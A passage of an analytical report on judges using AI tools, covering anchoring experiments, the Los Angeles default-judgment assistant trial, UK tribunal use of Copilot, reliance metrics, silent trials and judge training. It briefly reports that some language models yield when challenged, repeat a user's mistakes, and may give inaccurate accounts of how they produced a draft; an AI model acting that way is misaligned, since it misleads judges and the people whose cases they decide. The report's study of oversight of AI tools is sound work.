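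The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements and asked participants to rate guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, participants who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18, and those who saw it first gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Both effects are medium-sized, about half a standard deviation.

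Again, the advantage of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the wrong rating. By then, 31.3% of those who had judged first were accurate in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others. The share who accepted at least one wrong rating was also similar, at 21.1% and 24.2% respectively.

Showing the advice later may also make it less helpful. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw correct ratings for two cases before judging them got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged them without ratings. The second experiment found no significant difference, so it is unclear how much a judge loses by waiting.

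There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to courts. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, but a judge, unlike the participants, can question witnesses and has to sign the order. The evidence was also deliberately one-sided, and wrong advice may have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. The second screen asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, not their own. A court could show the judge her provisional view beside the recommendation and ask what in it justifies a change. That might protect an accurate first view better, but the experiments didn't test it.

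An earlier study by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, had a more encouraging result. Participants estimated the probability that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise theirs.

On this evidence, a provisional view is a good way to find out what the judge thinks independently, but it may not stop a wrong recommendation from affecting the final order. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion and a third party resolving any disagreement. In a court, the third party would probably be another judge. That judge's workload would depend on how often the software disagreed, and a tool that produces mostly false flags would take up a lot of their time.

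### Whether the software is like a law clerk

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, objects to when judges see the AI's recommendations in his county's pilot of Learned Hand. He told the Los Angeles Times that even a clerk's tentative ruling greatly influences a judge if it arrives "before the judge has taken their own position". He does not object to software that saves time on repetitive work, such as motions that keep citing the same cases.

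The court's spokesman replied that clerks have long helped judges with drafts. Judges in the pilot also have to review and edit a draft before they adopt it.

The long use of clerks doesn't really answer Hochman, because he made the same complaint about them. If a clerk's draft sways a judge who hasn't yet formed a view, that history shows only that courts have tolerated the problem. The comparison with clerks works better as an argument for consistency, because a court that lets clerks draft first needs a reason to forbid software from doing so. The study by Agudo and colleagues can't provide that reason, because it had no group that received the same wrong advice from a person.

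One possible reason is that a judge can question a clerk about how he wrote the draft. She can ask which exhibits he read, which argument gave him the most trouble and what he left out. If he skipped the bank statements, he can say so, and she can read them herself. When she asks a language model the same questions, it generates new text, which may not accurately describe how it produced the draft. Its agreement may also be weaker evidence than a clerk's, since some models give way when challenged, as Suttle and Lillis found. And over a year a judge learns that a particular clerk is careless with dates, but an update can suddenly change a model's weaknesses.

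Software also has some advantages over a clerk. A judge would rarely ask a clerk to draft the opposite ruling on a routine motion, but software can do it in minutes. Some clerks may also be reluctant to tell a judge that her first idea is wrong. She can also have the software remove the proposed outcome and keep the citations.

Clerks also make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose 100 judges each have a clerk, and each clerk has a 5% chance of misreading a new statute. On average, five chambers will get it wrong, and the other 95 will issue rulings that conflict with theirs, so lawyers will notice and appeal. Now suppose all 100 judges use one system with the same 5% chance of error. The average is still five, but either all the chambers get it wrong or none do, and if all do, there are no conflicting rulings to alert lawyers to the mistake.

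This example is exaggerated, because judges will correct some drafts and the same model can give different answers to the same question. A shared system is also easier to repair, since one correction reaches every chamber. But someone has to find the error first, and courts may be adopting the software faster than they can share what they learn about it. Learned Hand's chief executive says courts in ten states use the company's software. Michigan's Supreme Court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal, where a repeated error could keep many cases from being heard.

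The software can also imitate a judge's style from samples of her past writing. A clerk's draft often contains phrases the judge would not use, which remind her that somebody else wrote it. If a draft sounds like her own work, she may find it harder to read critically.

Using the software later would avoid much of Hochman's objection. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. In Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), he says he "knew the answer" to the task, so he could recognise an acceptable result. A judge who asks for a draft because she hasn't had time to find the answer can't check it that way.

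### Issue lists in the UK's immigration tribunals

Judges in the UK's immigration tribunals use AI before the hearing and after drafting a decision. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, the judiciary has trained these judges to use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The tribunals have a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year earlier, and judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing.

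Before the hearing, Copilot can index the parties' documents, summarise the evidence and build a timeline. It can also list the issues in dispute and insert them into a template for the decision. Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, presented some of these uses in a training video. He said that judges arrive better prepared because the work is already done. After the hearing, a judge can ask Copilot how fully her decision deals with the evidence and arguments, and what it omits.

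The instructions tell judges not to use AI for analysis. HM Courts and Tribunals Service says the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate and does not help analyse or weigh the evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) supports using AI to help with judicial decisions but not to replace them. Baroness Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, described the division of labour to a parliamentary committee as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

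A list of disputed issues is hard to place on either side of that line. Suppose a woman appeals against a refusal of asylum. She says that a militia threatened her and, later in her statement, that the police in another city turned her away. The software can find where the parties disagree mostly by comparing documents, but working out which disagreements matter to the legal result requires a view of the law. If the software treats the episode with the police as background, the list may omit the question of whether she could get protection. The judge would then prepare for a hearing about the threat and write the decision in a template with no heading for the police.

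The wording of a question can also influence the judge. "Why did the appellant wait two years to claim asylum?" leaves the judge to decide whether the delay matters, while "Did the delay damage the appellant's credibility?" suggests that it might.

Quebec's courts have adopted stricter guidelines for generative AI. Judges may use it to revise or translate their own writing and to find information in specified sources, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. They may not use it to characterise facts or interpret their relevance. A Quebec judge could use it to find every mention of the police, but probably couldn't ask it for a list of the issues that matter. Judges also should not give AI tools their draft judgments, which would rule out the tribunals' check for omissions. This is partly to protect confidentiality, since Quebec's judges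 have no approved, secure system.

The Home Office, which makes the first decision on asylum claims, is in a similar dispute over its tools. One uses GPT-4o to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, and another answers questions about country policy documents. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, argue that both tools write new text instead of retrieving existing information, so they can leave out facts that matter to the decision. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* quotes a legal opinion that makes the same distinction. Alsherif works for the group, which campaigns for a ban on the tools. The Home Office responds that caseworkers cannot use the summary alone to decide a claim, according to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*.

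Both sides may be right, because a summary doesn't decide the claim, but a caseworker who relies on it may never learn about a fact it omits. Similarly, an issue list is part of the analysis whenever a judge adopts it without forming her own idea of what the case is about. She could reduce the risk by reading the grounds of appeal before the list, and by asking both parties at the start of the hearing whether anything is missing. A lawyer for the woman would probably mention the police, but an appellant without a lawyer might not know that the omission matters.

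The check after drafting could catch the missing issue, but only if the software compares the decision with the original documents. If it uses a summary it wrote before the hearing, and that summary omits the police, the check won't detect that the decision omits them too.

### What appears beside the recommendation

A judge can check a citation more easily than an explanation. If the screen shows that the debtor last paid in March 2021 and links to page 2, she can confirm the source in seconds. An explanation that the account history is consistent with a timely lawsuit may seem more thorough, but she would have to read the history to test it. Learned Hand's drafts link to the authorities they cite, and the company says that a separate process checks every sentence. But links can't help the judge find a document that the software missed.

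Experiments outside the courts suggest that explanations can increase acceptance without improving decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations other than a display of the AI's confidence could have no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate.

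A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, which a court can check on old files. Even then, a judge may stop checking findings marked "90% confident" and so accept the one in ten that is wrong. Showing how flags of the same type performed in testing would often be more useful. In Los Angeles, at most about 27% of the assistant's chain-of-title flags were correct. A reviewer who knew this would open the file before refusing a request, however high the confidence figure.

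Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. It showed how strongly the AI favoured one group and which facts contributed to the bias. The participants were 48 lay people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, who decided whether to grant people parole. The researchers built the profiles of those people from real criminal records in Florida, but changed race and sex so that neither was related to reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation and 32 with a recommendation and the chart. The researchers didn't use a real AI. They balanced the recommendations so that half were right, and generated the charts from random numbers.

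Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The researchers also calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women. These gaps were smallest with the chart, and the researchers conclude that fairness explanations significantly reduced bias compared with people deciding alone.

The different numbers of decisions make this conclusion doubtful. Suppose an unbiased participant has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate. If she judges four Black and four white candidates, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 27 percentage points between her accuracy for the two groups. With 16 candidates from each group, the average gap falls to about 14 points.

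| Average gap in accuracy | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI recommendation (16) | With recommendation and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Expected from luck alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate as gaps produced by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the different numbers of questions, but these figures suggest the effect could account for the whole improvement. A court shouldn't adopt fairness charts based on this result.

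Participants' parole denials also became more accurate. The average share of denials that went to people who later reoffended rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the chart. Small numbers may have distorted this result too, since a person who makes only eight decisions may deny parole just once or twice, and one mistake then changes her score a lot.

Even if an accurate chart showed the judge that a tool is generally too strict with Black candidates, she still might not know whether it is too strict with the man in front of her. If she corrected for the bias in every case, she would release some people whom the tool had assessed correctly.

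Delaying the recommendation takes less work than requiring a written provisional view, but it doesn't ensure that the judge examines the evidence first. If the screen stays blank for three minutes, she could read the bank statements or answer her email. It would be better to show the recommendation once she has entered the date she found. Agudo and colleagues tested the order of the steps, not a timed pause, so their results don't show that waiting alone would help.

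### Reasons for overriding and for accepting

A court may want a judge to explain why she departed from a recommendation, since the explanation helps developers find errors and the parties understand the order. But if she has to write reasons only when she disagrees, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

Suppose there are only two possible decisions, and a mistake in either direction does harm H. The judge thinks the recommendation has a probability q of being wrong. Without any paperwork, she should override when q is above 50%. Now add a cost c for writing the reasons, which includes the risk that an appeal court will criticise them. Accepting has an expected cost of q × H, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × H + c. Overriding is the cheaper choice only when

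q > 1/2 + c / (2H)

If a judge must give reasons only when she rejects the recommendation, and writing them seems a fifth as bad to her as making a mistake, she will reject it only when she is more than 60% sure that the software is wrong. If she is 55% sure, she will sign it. Few judges would do this calculation, but one with thirty files left at four o'clock may behave as if she had. If the court requires equally demanding reasons for either choice, the effort of writing them no longer favours signing, and the threshold falls to 50%.

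RisCanvi, used in Catalonia, makes disagreeing take more work than agreeing. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its assessment needs a second person to validate the change, and officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. In the researchers' own experiments, where changing a rating took a couple of clicks, most people rejected the wrong ratings. The extra step may discourage officials from disagreeing, but the comparison can't prove it because the experiments used obvious errors, while officials see real assessments that may usually be reasonable.

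Requiring judges to give reasons for accepting a recommendation takes time too. One minute for each of 30,000 debt requests adds up to 500 hours a year. The requirement may also produce a stock phrase, such as "reviewed and agreed", that a judge can paste into any order. Judges in England and Wales must already review, verify and approve every AI output they use in their work, as Legal Cheek reports, but a court could reduce that duty to ticking a box.

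A more useful requirement is a short answer that depends on the file, such as the date of the last payment and the page that proves it. The judge in the debt case would still get this wrong if she copied March 2021 from page 2. But page 2 is part of the complaint, which is not sworn evidence, so a colleague checking a sample of accepted recommendations could see the mistake without rereading the file. The software should leave the answer box empty, because the judge could also accept a prefilled date and page without reading them.

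## Testing the judge and the tool together

After a court decides what the judge will see and when, it still has to find out whether her decisions improve. Tests of the software alone can't show this.

### Why the tool's accuracy is not enough

The software can correct or mislead the judge only when the two disagree. For a question with two possible answers, such as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied",

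team accuracy = human accuracy + a × P(tool right, human wrong) − o × P(tool wrong, human right)

Human accuracy is how often the judge is right without the tool, and each P is the share of all cases with that kind of disagreement. The variable a is the share of recommendations she accepts among those that would correct her, and o is the share she accepts among those that would mislead her. The formula assumes that she keeps her correct answer when the tool agrees with it, and that she doesn't discover a mistake that she and the tool both make.

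Suppose a judge working alone is right 85% of the time. With a tool, she accepts 80% of the recommendations that would correct her and 40% of those that would mislead her. The table compares two hypothetical tools.

| | Tool that is right 92% of the time | Tool that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, judge wrong | 12% | 8% |
| Tool wrong, judge right | 5% | 13% |
| Accuracy of the judge with the tool | 92.6% | 86.2% |
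| Accuracy if she accepts everything | 92% | 80% |

With the better tool, her accuracy is 85% + 0.8 × 12% − 0.4 × 5% = 92.6%. Her review adds only 0.6 percentage points compared with accepting every recommendation, so a trial with this tool would hardly distinguish a careful judge from one who accepts everything. With the worse tool, her review adds 6.2 points. But if she had got used to a good tool and also accepted 80% of the misleading recommendations, her accuracy with the worse tool would be 81%, lower than without any tool.

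A change to the screen can increase both a and o. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the study by Bansal and colleagues mentioned above, found that explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the example with the better tool, raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 and o from 0.4 to 0.64 would leave the judge's accuracy unchanged at 92.6%.

It also matters whether the judge and the tool make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a team can beat both its members only if their errors don't coincide too often. Its example is two radiologists, each right 75% of the time, who trained at the same institution and learned the same habits. They probably can't improve by combining their opinions.

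A court may therefore do better with a less accurate tool if that tool shares fewer of the judge's mistakes. Suppose one tool is right 92% of the time but shares most of her mistakes, so it could correct her in 8% of cases and mislead her in 1%. With the same habits as before, she would decide 91% of cases correctly. With a tool that is right 90% of the time but could correct her in 13% of cases and mislead her in 8%, she would decide 92.2% correctly.

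### What a fair trial needs

To compare decisions made with and without the software, a court should randomly assign judges to use it, because judges who volunteer may be more careful or more comfortable with computers than their colleagues. Both groups should also review the same files, particularly when defects are rare. If only six files in 200 have a certain defect and the court splits the files between the groups, one group could easily get five of them.

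Experts should settle the correct answers before they see the software's findings. Otherwise the software may influence them too, and the trial would count the software's mistakes as correct answers.

Judges in the test should have the same time limit as they do at work. A judge with plenty of time can open every cited page, so a test without time pressure may show little over-reliance on the tool even if over-reliance would be common when judges are busy.

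The trial also needs enough cases in which the tool is wrong. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of misleading recommendations. The margin of error for that share would be about 30 percentage points in a trial with ten such recommendations, and about 10 in a trial with 100. If the tool is wrong in 5% of findings where the reviewer would be right without it, counted as a share of all findings, the court needs about 2,000 findings to get 100 misleading recommendations.

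Asking reviewers how sure they are is no substitute for testing whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Checking a court file is different from checking a program, but a missing page can be as hard to notice as a hidden defect in code.

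### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the Los Angeles assistant by randomly assigning 66 law students to review cases either alone or with the assistant. A research attorney from the court helped design 80 minutes of training, which included real files, practice reviews and time for questions. The two groups then went to separate rooms, and neither knew what the other was doing.

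Each student received 12 randomly assigned cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups used the same checklist and case files, but only one group saw the assistant's findings and citations. The results cover 204 reviews in each group. (Twelve cases for each of 66 students would make 792 reviews, and the paper doesn't explain why the results include only 408.)

Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant (a 6.0% relative gain). Students with the assistant also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. These figures imply that a case took about five minutes and 45 seconds without the assistant and four minutes and 15 seconds with it, which is still slightly longer than the four minutes the court's attorneys have.

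The table shows where accuracy improved. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Requirement | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with assistant | Wrong rejections alone | Wrong rejections with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 42 | 23 |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 26 | 9 |
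| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 25 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | no defects | no defects | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | no defects | no defects | 7 | 3 |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 13 | 18 |

Across all seven requirements, students made 167 mistakes alone and 91 with the assistant. Wrong rejections, where a student rejected a requirement that the file met, fell from 145 to 77 and accounted for nearly nine tenths of the improvement. Missed defects fell from 22 to 14. Six of the eight additional defects students caught with the assistant were requests for more money than the complaint had claimed.

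This matters because the Los Angeles court errs in the opposite direction, by granting judgment in defective cases. If the court's attorneys rarely reject a sound file, the assistant can't prevent many wrong rejections, and the trial may overstate how much the assistant would improve their accuracy. But the attorneys may miss more defects than the students did, and so would gain more from help in finding them. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students' readiness to reject may have hidden some of this benefit.

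There is especially little evidence on the most serious defects. Only eleven reviews involved a defect that should have led to rejection, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Students caught eight of these alone and nine with the assistant.

### How 93% accuracy can hide missed defects

The results for the chain of title, the record of who has owned the debt, show how misleading the accuracy figures can be. Six of the 204 reviews involved a defect in the chain of title. Students with the assistant caught three of the six (a recall of 0.50). Their precision was 0.21. If three correct rejections were 21% of all their rejections, they rejected about 14 files, about 11 of which had no such defect.

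The students made about 14 mistakes in 204 reviews, an accuracy of 93%. Marking every file "Satisfied" would have been 97% accurate. Across all seven requirements, marking everything "Satisfied" would have produced 89 mistakes, two fewer than the students made with the assistant.

The assistant did help with the chain of title. Students working alone made about 22 wrong rejections, and the assistant saved some companies from a needless refusal. But students working alone also caught three of the six defects, and the assistant made no measurable difference for people sued by a company that couldn't prove it owned the debt.

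Six defects are too few to estimate what share of such defects reviewers would catch in practice. Catching three of six is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The results also changed between versions of the paper. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reported the same trial before some cases were excluded, with 217 reviews in each group. In that version, each group caught five of nine chain-of-title defects. Recall for charge-off balance defects was lower with the assistant in the earlier version (13 of 17, compared with 14 without it) but higher in the later one (12 of 14, compared with 11).

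### How far the results apply to the court

The students were new to debt cases, while the court's staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. Experience could change how well people use the assistant. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who were more accurate on their own were better at accepting its correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. The court's attorneys might therefore do better than the students, though the trial can't confirm this.

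The effect of the ten-minute limit is also uncertain. Worledge and colleagues point out that with a four-minute limit, people working alone might miss more defects, so the assistant could improve accuracy more. The time saving could shrink or disappear if both groups used all the time they had. People with the assistant would also have less time to open the cited pages, and might accept more of its mistakes.

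If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied. Most requirements were satisfied, so this usually gave the student credit for work she hadn't done. If the file had a defect in one of those requirements, the defect counted as a miss even though she had never approved the requirement. Students averaged less than six minutes per case, so the website probably filled in few answers, but it would fill in more under a four-minute limit.

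Both groups also had an explicit checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure and may have improved accuracy by itself. A court that introduced the checklist and the assistant together could easily credit the assistant with any gain from the checklist. The answers treated as correct were the majority view of law students.

The trial lasted only four hours. Attorneys who use the assistant for months may learn where it tends to fail, or may stop checking it.

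These results don't carry over to other kinds of tool. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut review time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, 59 law students drafted much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

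### Measuring reliance

To calculate a and o, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without the tool. They can ask for a first answer, show the recommendation, then ask for a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results when the first answer and the recommendation differ.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
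| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |

Suppose a judge decides 500 cases. In 60 of them, her first answer is wrong and the tool is right. She switches to the tool's answer in 48 of those, so a is 48/60, or 0.8. In another 25, her first answer is right and the tool is wrong. She switches in 10 of those, so o is 10/25, or 0.4. The cases where her first answer matches the recommendation can't be used to measure reliance, because she would have given the same answer without the tool.

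Researchers don't always use these names the same way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three sets of terms. In one, accepting any wrong recommendation is over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong without it. In another, switching from a wrong answer to the tool's correct one is "beneficial over-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent experiments, also found several measures in use. A court that reads about a low rate of over-reliance should therefore check what the researchers counted.

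Worledge and colleagues compared students who had the assistant with students who reviewed the same cases alone, without asking for a first answer. When the assistant was wrong, students who used it corrected most of its mistakes, but students working alone avoided slightly more of them. This pattern appeared across the requirements, though it affected few cases in each. When the assistant was right, its users generally adopted its finding, and these gains outweighed the losses from over-reliance.

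Comparing different people makes each result less certain, because one student may have been more careful than the other. But asking for an answer before showing the finding changes the task, so comparing separate groups gives a more realistic test if a court plans to show the finding first.

### Planting errors

If the tool rarely makes mistakes, researchers can add some. They might take a closed case like the one with the bounced payment, show reviewers an incorrect finding of "Satisfied" on the time limit, and count how many accept it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls such errors "canaries" and treats missed ones as direct evidence that a reviewer's judgement has deteriorated.

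A missed error doesn't by itself prove over-reliance, because the reviewer might have missed the problem without the tool. Some reviewers should therefore review the same file with no recommendation. If 30% of them miss the bounced payment, compared with 55% of those who see the wrong finding, the wrong finding raised the miss rate by about 25 percentage points.

The errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as a missed page or a misread date. Reviewers will easily catch absurd errors, so the court will learn little about how they perform in ordinary work. Too many errors would also distort the result. If a tool is normally wrong one time in 20 but half its recommendations in the trial are wrong, reviewers will soon stop trusting it. It would be better to recruit more reviewers than to add errors. At the normal error rate, 25 people who each see 80 recommendations will give 100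 responses to wrong ones.

Planted errors are safest in closed cases. If a court plants errors in live cases, it has to correct each one before the judge signs, or a person could lose a case because of the test.

### How the trial can change what it measures

A judge may treat a recommendation differently depending on how often she receives one, so the design of a trial can affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways this could happen.

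- A judge who sees recommendations in only some cases may ignore them to keep her decisions consistent.
- A tool that marks too many people as high risk may recommend more action than she can take, so she follows it less.
- A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may lose trust in it.

An invented example shows how large the first effect could be. Suppose the probability that a judge follows a recommendation she disagrees with is

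0.2 + 0.4 × share of her cases with a recommendation

Suppose a judge would follow the tool's recommendation in 40% of the cases where she would have decided differently if she sees recommendations in half her cases, and in 60% if she sees them in all her cases. Suppose also that in 30% of cases the tool recommends cash bail and she would have chosen release. An experiment that shows her recommendations in half her cases would find that the tool increases cash bail by 12 percentage points in that half (0.4 × 30%). After the court adopts the tool for every case, the increase would be 18 points (0.6 × 30%).

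The other two effects could make a trial misleading in a similar way. If a court tests the software with a low threshold for flags and later raises it, judges may follow the remaining flags more often than they did in the trial. A trial of an early, inaccurate version may also understate how much a more accurate one would influence judges.

Raji and Liu applied their models to data from the Dane County trial, which randomised cases rather than judges. Changing how many recommendations each simulated judge saw altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges behave as the models predict, so it shows only how large the distortion could be. Imai and colleagues had tested whether a recommendation in one case affected decisions in later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that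 this test could not detect the effect they describe, because it changed the order of the cases but not the share that came with recommendations.

One solution is to assign judges, rather than cases, to groups, so that some judges see recommendations in every case and others see none. But a court has far fewer judges than cases, so one unusually strict judge could distort the comparison.

A trial in Pakistan had enough judges for this design. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report randomly assigning 1,559 trial judges to groups with or without access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani law and helps with drafting. They estimate that a district resolved about 6% more cases when a typical share of its judges had the tool and training in how to use it. The appeal rate didn't rise.

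The researchers also used a language model to compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the trial began, and found no decline in quality. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

This is strong evidence that practising judges will use such a tool, but much weaker evidence that their decisions were right, because nobody independently established the correct answers. An appeal also depends on a litigant noticing the mistake and having the means to challenge it. In Los Angeles debt cases, where few defendants respond to the lawsuit, a court could make many more mistakes without seeing more appeals.

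### Running the tool silently

A court can first run the software on new cases without showing its recommendations to the people deciding them. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital that ran AI software on chest X-rays this way. The radiologists couldn't see the software's output, and the researchers reviewed it afterwards.

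Silent running can reveal problems that tests on old cases miss. *The silent trial* describes software that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. Its developers measured how likely it was to give a higher score to an infant with a blockage than to one without. This probability was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on new patients, the same as guessing. The developers found that the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had changed. After they dealt with these changes, the probability recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. Court software could fail in the same way if, for example, a large debt buyer started using a new form.

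A court can also use silent running to estimate the two kinds of disagreement in the formula. Suppose the software reads 1,000 new requests and disagrees with the staff on 170. Experts could examine those files and find that the software was right in 120 and the staff in 50, matching the 12% and 5% in the first example. They should also check a sample of the files where both agreed, since both may have missed the same page. Silent running can't measure a and o, because nobody can accept or reject a recommendation.

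Hiding the software's findings can harm defendants in live cases. For example, if the software detects that a debt is too old to sue on but nobody looks at the finding, the court may order the defendant to pay it. A separate attorney could check the serious findings after the staff have recorded their decision but before the judge signs. This would protect the defendant without affecting the comparison.

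Courts would have to work out many of these details themselves. Even healthcare, where silent trials are more familiar, has no formal guidance on how to run them, according to research cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

Los Angeles may soon provide better evidence than the student trial. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports new funding to pilot and evaluate the assistant in real courts. A year of debt requests should contain far more than six defects in the chain of title, but the researchers will still need experts to find the ones that both the staff and the assistant miss.

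## Preparing judges and supervising the tool in use

A trial shows how some people performed with one version of a tool. Before a court gives the tool to a judge, it should find out whether she can do the checking her role requires. Afterwards, the court has to watch for changes in the software, the law and her habits.

### What a judge should be able to do first

A judge is ready to use a tool if she can do four things.

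1. Say what the court tested it on. If she uses the Los Angeles assistant, for example, she should know that its test included no file without a valid declaration.
2. Find the evidence in the file, including evidence the software didn't cite. In the case of the bounced payment, she has to get from the date on page 2 to the bank statement on page 38.
3. Recognise the tool's typical errors. A checklist assistant may miss a page, while drafting software may apply an old version of a statute or leave out an argument.
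4. Decide the case without it. A court can't easily suspend a faulty tool if its judges no longer know how to manage alone.

Judges need more than an accuracy figure to understand how well the tool works. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that ordinary users may not know what a benchmark score means, and suggests simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform. One page would be enough for a judge. It could give the number of defective files in the test, how many of them the tool caught, how often its flags were right, and which kinds of case the court left out.

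### Lectures and practice

Training needs to include closed files in which some of the tool's findings are wrong, because a lecture on what the court tested and on common errors can't show whether a judge would catch one. After reviewing the files, the judge needs to learn which errors she missed and where the evidence was. She rarely gets this feedback in daily work, because usually nobody tells her when she has approved a wrong finding.

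Practice probably prepares judges better than a lecture does, but there is little evidence for this. The trial of the Los Angeles assistant did not compare the two, because both groups of law students received the same training, including practice reviews.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an intervention to improve AI literacy, the understanding of how AI works and where it fails. Participants ranked items by their value for survival and worked with an AI assistant. The intervention had no significant effect on their final performance, and the only significant predictor was their initial accuracy. People with better first rankings also got better advice, and the advice was worse when the assistant repeated more of a person's own mistakes. Similarly, if a judge wrongly assumes that a debt is within the time limit and asks a chatbot to explain why, it may repeat her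 mistake and give reasons for it. A useful exercise would be to ask again with the opposite assumption and compare the answers.

Professional knowledge seems to help people avoid being misled by AI, though not always. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. Tutors made fewer of these mistakes than lay participants overall, but the difference wasn't significant when the AI only explained its reasoning. This is a little worrying because drafting software produces pages of reasoning, although findings about tutors may not apply to judges.

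Training can also make a judge distrust a tool's recommendations even when they are right. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 recommendations, and every question has two possible answers. Before a lecture on AI errors, a judge accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, so she makes 105 mistakes by rejecting 45 right recommendations and accepting 60 wrong ones. After the lecture, she accepts 85% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, so she accepts fewer wrong recommendations but makes 135 + 45 = 180 mistakes in total. A court that evaluates its training should therefore count both the right recommendations judges reject and the wrong ones they accept.

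Small practice sets are better for giving judges feedback than for testing them. A judge who catches only half of a tool's errors on average still has about a 19% chance of catching at least four in a set that contains five.

### Training programmes for judges

Uzbekistan plans to introduce software that prepares court documents automatically, as part of its digitalisation programme for 2025 to 2027 (Tashkent Times, 2026). In *Preventive psychological preparation of judges for the implementation of artificial intelligence systems*, Gulyamov (2026), a law professor in Tashkent, proposes training for the country's new Academy of Justice. Judges would first learn about the risk of automation bias, then learn to evaluate recommendations critically, and finally form lasting habits for working with the software. The training would also address their professional autonomy and anxiety about the technology.

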